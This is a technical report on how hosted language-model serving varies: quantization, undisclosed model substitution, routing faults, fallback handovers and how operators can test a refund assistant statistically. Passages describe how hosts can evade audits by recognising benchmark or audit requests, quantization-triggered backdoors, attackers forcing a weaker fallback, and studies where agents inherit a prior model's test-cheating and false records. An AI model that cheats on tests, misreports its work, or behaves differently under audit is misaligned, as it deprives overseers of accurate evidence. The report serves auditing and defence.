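Sampling defaults varied as well. Six of the endpoints ignored the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and two added their own system prompt. Even Qwen's developer penalized words that had already appeared. If the shop lowered the temperature to make refund decisions more predictable, it would have no effect on hosts that ignore the setting.

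### Honest variation, undisclosed quantization and substitution

Most differences in how hosts serve the same model are ordinary engineering. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest host as one that runs the claimed weights but may use a different engine, batching method or way of splitting text into tokens. A host engages in undisclosed quantization when it serves a lower-precision version without making this clear to customers, and in substitution when it serves another model or version under the advertised name.

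The distinction determines how much of the existing evidence might still apply to the shop's safety case. If only the engine differs, tests of the same weights are a reasonable starting point. If the weights have been quantized, the shop also needs evidence that the rounding has not changed the behaviour in question. If the provider has substituted a different model, the shop is using one it has not tested.

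Some resellers substitute models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. About 46% of the endpoints in that study failed a model identity check, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These findings probably don't generalize to large, established hosts. But even a host that developed the model itself can serve the wrong configuration by accident.

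### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, using chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It aims for the same quality everywhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

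About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a small error rate quickly affects many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual errors were not independent because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than the average user.

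On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring servers that used Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or code might have an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

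This fault was especially hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

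The second and third faults did not affect customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI. The routing error did, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The 16% in the worst hour was almost 90 times the Bedrock peak. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by the other two faults.

Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluation results were noisy. User reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. At first the error rate was 0.8%, so only about four prompts in an ordinary 500-prompt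 test would have gone to the wrong servers.

Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, one day before the routing fix was due to finish rolling out on Bedrock. An operator using Bedrock could therefore have seen the incident marked as resolved while some of its requests could still go to the wrong servers. The postmortem discusses answer quality but gives no measurements of whether the faults changed what Claude refused.

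### Quantization and refusals

There is little evidence on how serving differences affect safety. Most of it comes from small models that researchers quantized themselves.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the quality score improved, or fell by no more than two percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantization methods.

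| Model and method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

An operator who checked only quality could have approved all four. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in the six models. Language models judged the answers, so some labels may be wrong, but relabelling 11,470 answers with a second, stronger judge did not remove any of the dangerous cases.

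Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization changed harmful compliance in both directions. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not a clear improvement. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

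To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random or shuffled errors of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the change in refusals. This suggests that the specific pattern of rounding errors matters, so an operator can't tell from the label "4-bit" whether a model will refuse more or less often.

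The study also shows why comparing individual answers from two hosts can mislead. An 8-bit version produced about as many harmful answers as the original, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, in both directions. An operator has to compare failure rates over the same set of prompts and treat a single changed answer as weak evidence.

Neither study tested a live host or the large models that most commercial products rent, so the results are a reason to test quantized versions but do not show that large hosted models lose their refusals at similar rates. The audits of live endpoints by Mei, Wu, Zhang and their colleagues did not measure refusals. Kaya also cites research in which attackers deliberately built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantized. Tests of the original weights would miss such an attack.

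### Why a small share of substitutes is hard to detect

A dishonest host does not need to replace the model on every request. If it sends a share ε to a cheaper substitute, the answers come from the mixture

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

where *P* is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and *R* that of the substitute. Cai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect such a mixture with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how often answers have the same token in the same position, both within each set of samples and between the two sets. The squared discrepancy is zero if the host and the reference produce the same distribution. For a mixture, it is

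MMD²(*Q*, *P*) = ε² × MMD²(*R*, *P*)

When 20% of the answers come from a substitute, the signal is 4% as strong as when all of them do, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples. In the experiment, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version. For smaller models, the test rarely detected the 8-bit version even when that version produced every answer.

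Other text-based checks did little better. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers distinguished 8-bit versions from the originals with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A host could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

It can be easier to look for individual answers that the advertised model would almost never write. Suppose that a share *q* of the substitute's answers are of this kind. The probability of seeing at least one in *m* requests is

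1 − (1 − ε*q*)^*m*

If ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, 59 requests give a 95% chance of finding one. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of requests needed, whereas the MMD test would need four times as many. This advantage disappears if the genuine model also produces such answers, as it often will when the two models are closely related.

IRIS, an audit by Zhang and colleagues, uses requests for short random strings, such as a series of coin flips. Models have characteristic biases when they imitate randomness, and a classifier learns to recognise these biases. The researchers simulated dishonest gateways by mixing real answers from 17 models. When 30% of the answers came from a substitute model, IRIS detected the substitution with an average probability of 0.85 using 80 requests, and its false-alarm rate was 0.017. These results cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to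 test. The other 54 pairs included many closely related models, which are plausible substitutes for one another.

IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. These differences make it harder to accuse a host of substitution, because a test sensitive enough to detect a small change may also flag an honest host.

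### A test that allows for honest differences

Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to look for answers from another model while ignoring most honest variation. An auditor who has the weights of the advertised model can run the test.

1. Send 200 different prompts to the host and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the advertised model on each answer and note how probable it considers every token. The surprisal *s* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values.
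3. For each position, calculate the surprisal *H* that the model would produce on average, and its variance σ². Then give the whole answer the score *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ².
4. Repeat the scoring at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, and choose the one at which the 200 scores add up to as close to zero as possible.
5. Count the answers whose score is still above 3, and flag the host if the count exceeds a threshold.

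In an invented example, the surprisals of an answer's four tokens add up to 9.5. The model's own answers would total 3.0 on average in the same positions, with a total variance of 4.0. The score is (9.5 − 3.0) / √4.0 = 3.25, so the answer counts. A single token with a probability of about one in 5,000 would account for 8.5 of the 9.5.

Step 4 fits one temperature because an honest host may use a different temperature or a repetition penalty, which shifts all the answers together. The fit removes much of this shift, and if a few answers come from another model, they still stand out. Without this step, the test lost all its power in three of its four main settings.

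To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 honest configurations, including various penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each configuration, they found the number of high scores that would be exceeded in only 5% of audits, and they used the largest of these numbers as the threshold. For long answers from Qwen, the threshold was five high scores in 200 answers. If the scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one answer in 200 would score above 3, so the threshold leaves considerable room for honest differences.

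The main experiment used 143,955 responses. Across 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. The substitution tests mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers the researchers generated from the advertised one. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the detection rate was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The rate depended on which model was substituted.

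| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's host | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The previous release of Qwen was the hardest to detect. With long answers from its developer's platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even at 25% substitution and with 400 requests. The test is also largely insensitive to quantization, because the honest configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights. It flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits on short answers.

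An audit costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so the shop could run it often. But frequent testing produces false alarms. At the highest false-alarm rate in the study, weekly audits of one honest host would flag it between three and four times a year.

A clean test result may also be too weak to support the refund claim. Suppose the large model never grants a forbidden refund and the substitute grants one in 3% of cases. To keep the overall rate below one in 1,000, the substitute's share of requests must stay below 0.001 / 0.03, or about 3.3%. Even at 5% substitution, the test detected the third-party version of Qwen3.6-27B only 9% of the time on short answers and 19% on long ones.

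### Deviations that come and go

A host with many machines may serve most requests correctly while a few machines run something different. Wu and colleagues therefore measured both the average difference from a trusted reference and the most extreme differences across separate runs. They tested DeepSeek's own service and six third-party endpoints.

The average was based on 600 single-token requests to each endpoint, using 12 fixed prompts repeatedly. DeepSeek's own service matched the reference, with a statistic of almost exactly zero, while all six third-party endpoints differed significantly, with statistics from 0.12 to 0.57. An endpoint labelled as 8-bit was among the closest to the reference, so precision alone probably does not explain the ranking. The test cannot identify the cause, and a statistically significant difference does not necessarily mean worse answers.

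To measure extreme deviations, the researchers collected 20 long runs from each endpoint. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven endpoints but the second-largest maximum, so a short test could easily miss an occasional bad run.

Longer tasks give such runs more chances to cause failures. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, DigitalOcean's endpoint, which also showed the largest extreme deviations, passed 82.6% of the tasks with the least exposure to the model and 13.6% of those with the most. The link between the deviations and the failures is only suggestive, because the two tests ran at different times, and timeouts or faulty tool calls could also explain the failures. General question-answering accuracy showed little relation to either measure.

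### What an operator can check and what the host must attest

An operator can learn a lot about how a host serves a model without the host's help. Running 20 prompts at two temperatures can show whether the host ignores the temperature setting. Sending refund requests through the real tool interface shows whether the host formats tool calls correctly. Running the same refusal and policy tests on every host shows directly how the model behaves on each one, even when the cause of a difference is unknown.

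Checking a model's identity is harder. API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights, so an operator cannot use it for a closed model such as Claude. Even for an open model, running a reference copy may be expensive. Wu and colleagues report that Kimi K2's developer specifies at least 16 GPUs for one 8-bit version. Token probabilities give a stronger signal than text, but four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not provide them.

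External tests cannot show that a host treats ordinary requests the same way as requests it recognises as an audit. Output text alone also cannot show which component has changed, so the host has to supply that information.

| What the operator wants to know | What its own tests can show | What the host has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and refund decisions | Failure rates on the tested requests at that time | Notice of changes that could make the results outdated |
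| Identity of the model | A significant difference from a trusted reference | Proof of the exact weights |
| Precision and engine | Signs that something differs | The weight format and software version |
| Consistency between machines | Some intermittent faults, if it samples often | Evidence that every machine runs the stated configuration |

A written statement from the host makes the host accountable but does not prove what runs on its machines. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that protects software and data from interference, can provide stronger evidence. The hardware can attest to the software and weights inside this environment, and a customer can compare the result with published values. The customer then has to trust the hardware maker instead of the host.

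Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100. Throughput fell by about 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once. The larger obstacle is cooperation, because the host has to offer the service and customers need reference values for the weights and software.

Even a perfect attestation identifies the configuration without showing that it works. In August 2025, Anthropic's affected servers were running the code its engineers meant to deploy, but the compiler still produced wrong results. The shop would also have to test the attested configuration and compare its refund decisions with those from the host where the shop collected its original evidence.

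## Changing models within a conversation or task

Even a fully tested configuration may have to continue a conversation that another model began. A handover is the point at which one model continues from another's output. After a handover, the new model works from answers, promises and tool results that it did not produce, so tests in which it handled the whole conversation may not predict what it does next. The operator then has to assure a sequence of models.

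### Counting sequences

Not counting its safety classifier, the refund assistant has six configurations, one for each route. If it chooses a new route at every turn, a ten-turn conversation can follow 6^10 sequences. The operator can reduce this number by pinning, which keeps a conversation on the model that answered first.

| Rule | Possible sequences over ten turns |
|---|---|
| Choose again at every turn | 6^10 = 60,466,176 |
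| Change at most once | 6 + 9 × 6 × 5 = 276 |
| Pin to the first model | 6 |

Strict pinning rules out failover, so if the pinned host goes down mid-conversation, the customer has to wait or start again. Allowing one change keeps the conversation going but raises the number of possible sequences from six to 276. Pinning also doesn't prevent classifier timeouts, which can happen on any turn. Counting them turns the six sequences under strict pinning into 6 × 2^10 = 6,144.

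Most of the 60 million sequences will never occur, so the share of conversations with any handover matters more. If each turn after the first has a 2% chance of going to a different model than the turn before, about 17% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^9) contain at least one handover.

The number of possible model sequences grows faster for agents, which may take dozens of steps on one task. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) sorts routing strategies by when they choose a model: once before the task, once after some initial steps, separately at individual steps, or in a single one-way handover at a point the router chooses. With two models and 50 steps, choosing at every step allows about 10^15 sequences, while a one-way handover from the small model to the large one allows 50.

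### A handover in Anthropic's API

Anthropic documents its handovers between models in unusual detail. When a classifier declines a request to Fable 5.1, a second model answers within the same call if the operator has opted in. According to Anthropic, the operator can name up to three fallback models or let the API use the one recommended for the subject of the refusal. Anthropic may change these recommendations, so an operator that wants to test a fallback model before using it should name it.

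The second model's input depends on when the classifier declines and whether the operator streams answers to the customer as the model writes them.

| Classifier declines | Fallback model receives | Final answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The request | The fallback model's text |
| Partway, with streaming | The request and the text written so far | Text from both models |
| Partway, without streaming | The request | The fallback model's text |

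In the streaming case, the API closes the unfinished part of the answer, inserts a marker and lets the fallback model continue. The fallback model receives the partial text, but not the reasoning or tool calls that came with it. Anthropic tells operators to discard partial output when no fallback follows a refusal, but a streaming fallback keeps that text as the beginning of the answer. Two operators with the same models, prompts and filters can therefore pass different material to the fallback model if only one of them streams, so a safety case should list streaming among the configuration settings.

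When the operator's software sends the conversation back on the next turn, it should keep the text and the marker. It should drop any reasoning from before the marker, along with earlier calls to tools that run on the operator's side, such as the one that issues refunds. Calls to tools on Anthropic's servers should stay if their results are included. In June, if one of these server tools had already run when the classifier declined, the API returned the refusal instead of falling back. The November documentation no longer lists this exception, so an operator that relied on it should test the case again.

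A conversation can also lose reasoning when the model changes between turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the conversation carries Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks that only certain models can read. On the Claude API, switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 keeps the earlier reasoning, but switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 drops it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe the same behavior for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and add that the request still succeeds. Redirects from Fable to Opus therefore drop the earlier reasoning.

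The visible text remains, so the dropped reasoning blocks are easy to miss. The API lists them only if the request includes a beta setting. Anthropic says it checks these blocks for security, to stop anyone from replaying reasoning produced under one set of instructions with a different, possibly hostile, set.

### Sticky routing

After a fallback, Anthropic's API records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to it. This sticky routing saves the operator from paying for a predictable refusal on every turn. It resembles pinning but is weaker, because the API keeps the record for about an hour and uses it only for requests that include the fallback setting. Anthropic calls the feature "best-effort" and warns that the API may try the first model again at any time.

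A customer who comes back after a long lunch may therefore have gone from Fable to Opus and back. Fable then receives Opus's answers as part of the conversation, and its classifiers may decline again. The API recognises a conversation by a hash, or fingerprint, of its earlier content, so software that edits old messages could presumably also stop the API from recognising it.

In June, sticky routing worked only for non-streaming requests, but by November it also covered streaming requests. A streaming product that tried Fable first on every turn in June could therefore be sending many turns directly to Opus by November.

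A turn that goes straight to the fallback model has no marker, because no model declined it, so the operator has to check the response's model name and usage record instead. Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can help because it records the requested model and the one that answered, and counts the fallbacks in each test sample.

Operators who want to keep a conversation on one model more reliably can use Anthropic's client software, which stays with the model that accepted the conversation as long as its requests share one state object. Other products deliberately return to the original model. OpenClaw, an AI agent, can keep a session on the fallback model, test whether the original works again, and then switch back. It notifies the user of both switches, but not on each turn in between.

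### A refund paid twice

The following fault is hypothetical. Suppose the shop uses Fable 5.1 as its large model, with Opus 5 as the fallback, and streams its answers. Its software runs each tool call as soon as the full call arrives, without waiting for the rest of the answer. A customer asks for a $40 refund on a pesticide.

1. Fable writes "Your order qualifies, so I'm refunding $40 now" and calls the refund tool. The shop's software pays the $40.
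2. Fable begins a second tool call, to send the customer instructions for disposing of the pesticide. The biology classifier stops it.
3. The API passes the partial text to Opus, but neither tool call.
4. Opus reads a promise of a refund and finds no sign that anyone has paid it. It calls the refund tool, and the software pays another $40.
5. On the next turn, the software follows the documentation and removes Fable's tool calls from the history. Any model that reads the conversation now sees one refund.

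Neither model has made an unreasonable decision. Opus has also taken over a commitment without seeing the reasoning behind it, so if Fable had misread the returns policy, Opus would have had little reason to check. The shop's claim that no refund exceeds $200 is still true, because it applies to single payments, not the total for an order.

The shop could prevent the second payment by holding all tool calls until the answer is complete. Turning streaming off would also prevent this form of the fault, because the shop's software would never receive Fable's partial answer. A stronger protection is for the payment server to allow each item to be refunded only once. The server would have to recognise refunds by order and item, because the second model's tool call has a new identifier.

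### Inherited answers and inherited misconduct

Several experiments have measured what models do with a history they did not write. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) let one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, and a second model write the last. For models *A* and *B*, the effect of the switch is

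Δ(*A* → *B*) = score(*A* → *B*) − score(*B* → *B*)

where *B* → *B* means that *B* wrote the whole conversation. They tested nine models, which gives 72 ordered pairs, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark asks a series of questions about a passage. The other adds new instructions at each of three turns and checks whether the final answer follows all of them.

The switch had a statistically significant effect in 16 pairs on the first benchmark and 18 on the second, where chance would produce about four. On the instruction benchmark, GPT-5-nano scored 13 percentage points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost 8 points lower after GPT-5-nano. On the passage questions, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-nano, although the passage was still in the conversation. Khraishi and colleagues conclude that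 the later model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled instead of checking them against the source. A model handling refunds that did this would honour an earlier model's mistaken promise even with the returns policy in its prompt, but the experiment did not test such decisions.

One model's misconduct can also remain in the work after another model takes over. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that took over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. The pass rate of five leading models fell from 97% to 81%. A model that repaired the work without telling anyone also failed, so a failure does not always mean that the cheating stayed in the work.

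| Model | Resists pressure to do something unsafe | Reports misconduct | Takes over from a cheating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 100% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 100% | 64% |

Each column is based on at most 30 tasks, so small differences mean little. Still, a model that reports a teammate's misconduct in every test may handle inherited misconduct badly. An operator that tests its fallback only with fresh requests would miss this weakness.

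Checking that the earlier work was correct is also not enough. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies agents whose model changes between sessions of a long task. It compares histories with the same record of successes and failures, and finds that this record does not fully explain how the next model performs.

Evidence that a fallback model can continue unsafe text when it takes over mid-answer is only indirect. In Kaya's tests, small models sometimes continued harmful answers they had not started, but the tests did not include handovers between hosted models or the safeguards around those models.

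### Lost history

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a new model receives less of its predecessor's history. The study made 58,000 runs on 500 coding tasks with two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. Partway through a task, the second model took over the edited files with the full history, a summary of it, or no history at all.

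| Switch | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Switch with full history | Switch with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The figures are shares of tasks solved. Keeping the previous model's history helped the weak models but hurt the strong ones. With full history, switching from the weak model to the strong one recovered less than half of the difference between them. For the Claude pair, this switch cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start. Discarding Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

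A redirect from Fable to Opus passes the conversation to a less capable model without the earlier reasoning. Losing history hurt performance when switching in that direction, but Ganz and colleagues removed the entire history, whereas Anthropic's API keeps the visible conversation. These experiments did not measure the effect of losing only the reasoning or how often models repeated tool actions, so the double refund is plausible but has no measured rate. Coding benchmarks are poorly suited to finding this problem, because running the same command twice usually does no harm.

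### The replay gap

Evaluators can use recorded runs to test switching without running the models again. They take the log of one model's run, substitute another model's recorded output at some step, and assume that the rest would have happened as before. This works for single questions, but an agent's action determines what input it receives next. If the small model looked up an order and the large model would have asked for a photograph first, the steps recorded after the lookup don't show what would have happened after a switch to the large model.

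*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this error on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for agents to repair.

1. One model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-14B, attempted a task to the end.
2. At 30% and 70% of that run, the experiment made a fork. It started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated all earlier commands and restored the message history.
3. From each fork, the other model continued in one branch.
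4. In a control branch, the original model continued, to show how much runs differ without a switch.

There were about 900 runs. In step 2, 99.99% of the repeated commands returned the same codes as before, so faulty reconstruction cannot explain the results. The table shows how much of the recorded run stayed valid after the fork, meaning the part before the new branch departed from it.

| Switch | Fork | Still valid after a switch | Still valid in the control |
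|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, about three-quarters of the branches differed from the recording at the first action. The controls for the small model also varied a lot, even with random sampling turned off. The two models used different 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so part of the difference between them may come from the serving setup.

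There is much less evidence on final results. Switching changed whether the agent solved the task in five branches, compared with none of the 359 controls, but those five branches came from only three tasks. If switches and controls were equally likely to cause such a change, all three tasks would show it after a switch rather than in a control one time in eight. The models also solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks in the original runs.

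Gonuguntla then used recorded runs to predict the result of each switch. The predictions agreed with the live result 97% to 100% of the time, but mainly because nearly every run failed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the live result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five.

The experiment therefore shows convincingly that switching models changes what an agent does, but it cannot show how often the change affects the outcome with stronger models. Khraishi and colleagues recommend giving recorded conversations to a candidate fallback model and examining its next answer. This test is still sound because everything before that answer stays fixed. The refund assistant's shop could use it to check the first turn after a handover. For later turns, it would need a simulated customer and a test payment server that respond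 to what the new model does.

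## Testing a system whose serving model varies

When testers send requests to the refund assistant the way customers do, the router, the quotas and the day's faults determine which configuration answers each one. The result is a weighted average. If configuration *i* answers a share *w*ᵢ of the requests and fails on a share *f*ᵢ of those it answers, the failure rate of the whole product is

*F* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

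The sum covers every reachable configuration, and the shares add up to one. The failure rate *f*ᵢ must be measured on the requests that configuration *i* receives. For example, OpenAI's separate tests of the GPT-5 models show how each model handled the same prompts, but not how often it failed on the prompts the router would have sent it.

### How a good average hides a bad fallback

Suppose the shop simplifies its product to one main model and one fallback, which takes over during outages and when the quota runs out. In a normal month, the fallback handles 5% of refund requests and grants a forbidden refund in 1% of those. The main model never grants one. The product's failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, half the limit in the shop's safety case. The product meets the limit for the month as a whole, although the fallback fails ten times as often as the limit allows.

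The average depends on the shares, which can change within minutes.

| Situation | Share on the fallback | Fallback's failure rate | Product's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Last week of a month with heavy use | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Complete outage of the main model | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Fraudster who has used up the quota | 100% | 10% | 10% |

An outage changes the share of requests that the fallback model serves, but not its failure rate, provided it handles the requests it doesn't normally see equally well. A fraudster can change both by triggering the switch and then sending requests designed to deceive the fallback. Logs of ordinary traffic don't show the share or the failure rate under such an attack. If someone can choose which configuration serves their requests, the relevant figure is the failure rate of the weakest configuration, even if other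 customers rarely encounter it.

### How many tests each configuration gets

At 95% confidence, the upper bound *p* after *n* clean tests is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

The shop's original 3,000 tests all ran on one configuration. Suppose it now sends 3,000 random requests through the whole product and all of them pass. The bound on the product's failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But only about 150 of those requests will have reached the fallback, so the fallback's bound is 3/150, or 2%.

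A clean run is also quite likely even if the fallback is as bad as in the example. With a product failure rate of 0.05%, 3,000 random tests have a 22% chance of all passing.

To bring the fallback's bound down to 0.1%, the shop needs 3,000 clean tests on the fallback itself. Random testing would take about 60,000 requests to produce that many, and rarer configurations would require far more requests.

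| Share of requests | Tests received out of 3,000 | 95% upper bound | Random tests needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 5% | 150 | 2% | 60,000 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 18% | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% | 3,000,000 |

The last two bounds use the exact formula, because the rule of three is too pessimistic for very small samples.

Forcing the switch takes far fewer requests. The shop can block the main model's address in a test copy of the gateway and send 3,000 requests, all of which the fallback has to answer. This also tests whether the gateway switches at all and whether the fallback gets the right prompt, tools and filters. Calling the fallback directly would test only the model.

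The forced requests should resemble those the fallback would really receive. For an outage, that means a sample of all customer requests; for a quota fallback, requests from late in the month; and for a redirect, requests the classifier has flagged. If the switch can happen mid-task, testers need live runs, because a recording stops being valid once a different model acts.

Random tests are still needed alongside forced ones, because the shop can force only the configurations on its list. A random test can reach a configuration that nobody at the shop knows about, such as a new model version that a supplier is trying out.

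### When 3,000 tests are worth fewer

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Suppose the shop's testers wrote 100 refund scenarios and reworded each one 30 times. If the model handles the first version of a scenario correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 correctly. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to roughly 190 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

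Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, a preprint from October, give a real example of a shrinking sample. They examined four defences for AI agents and found no successful attack in 130 episodes, which would normally put the upper bound at 2.8%. When they matched the defended runs with comparable undefended ones, only ten episodes were informative, and the bound rose to 30.8%. (These are the upper ends of two-sided intervals, so they are slightly higher than the rule of three would give.)

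Sticky routing can also make repeated tests depend on one another. If testers repeat a conversation exactly within an hour of a fallback, Anthropic's API may send the repeats straight to the fallback model, so they never reach Fable or its classifier.

If the shop wants a 95% bound for each of its twelve configurations, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident in all twelve bounds at 0.1%, the shop needs about 5,500 clean tests on each configuration, or 66,000 in total. It could instead accept a looser bound for rare configurations that can do little harm.

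### Recording which model answered

These calculations require a test log that records the serving model, as Inspect's does. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that each test sample has a total for every pair of requested and serving models. A tester can filter for samples with a fallback and calculate their failure rate separately.

The fallback totals cover every part of the test, including the models that grade the answers. If a grader's own classifier blocks a dangerous answer, a different model may do the grading, and the sample shows a fallback even though the tested model answered every request itself.

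Refusals can also distort the results. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary output and usually scores it as zero, so in a test of ability it looks the same as a wrong answer. In a safety test, a refusal normally counts as a pass, so if a classifier blocks all the harmful prompts, the model behind it gets a perfect score without answering any of them. Testers can turn on an option that marks each refused sample as an error instead, but they also need a setting that lets the other samples continue, because otherwise the evaluation stops at the first refusal.

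Inspect's fallback feature works only with Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores the setting and prints a warning. The feature also covers only switches that follow a classifier's decision, so if the shop's gateway moves a request to another host after a timeout, the tester also needs the gateway's log.

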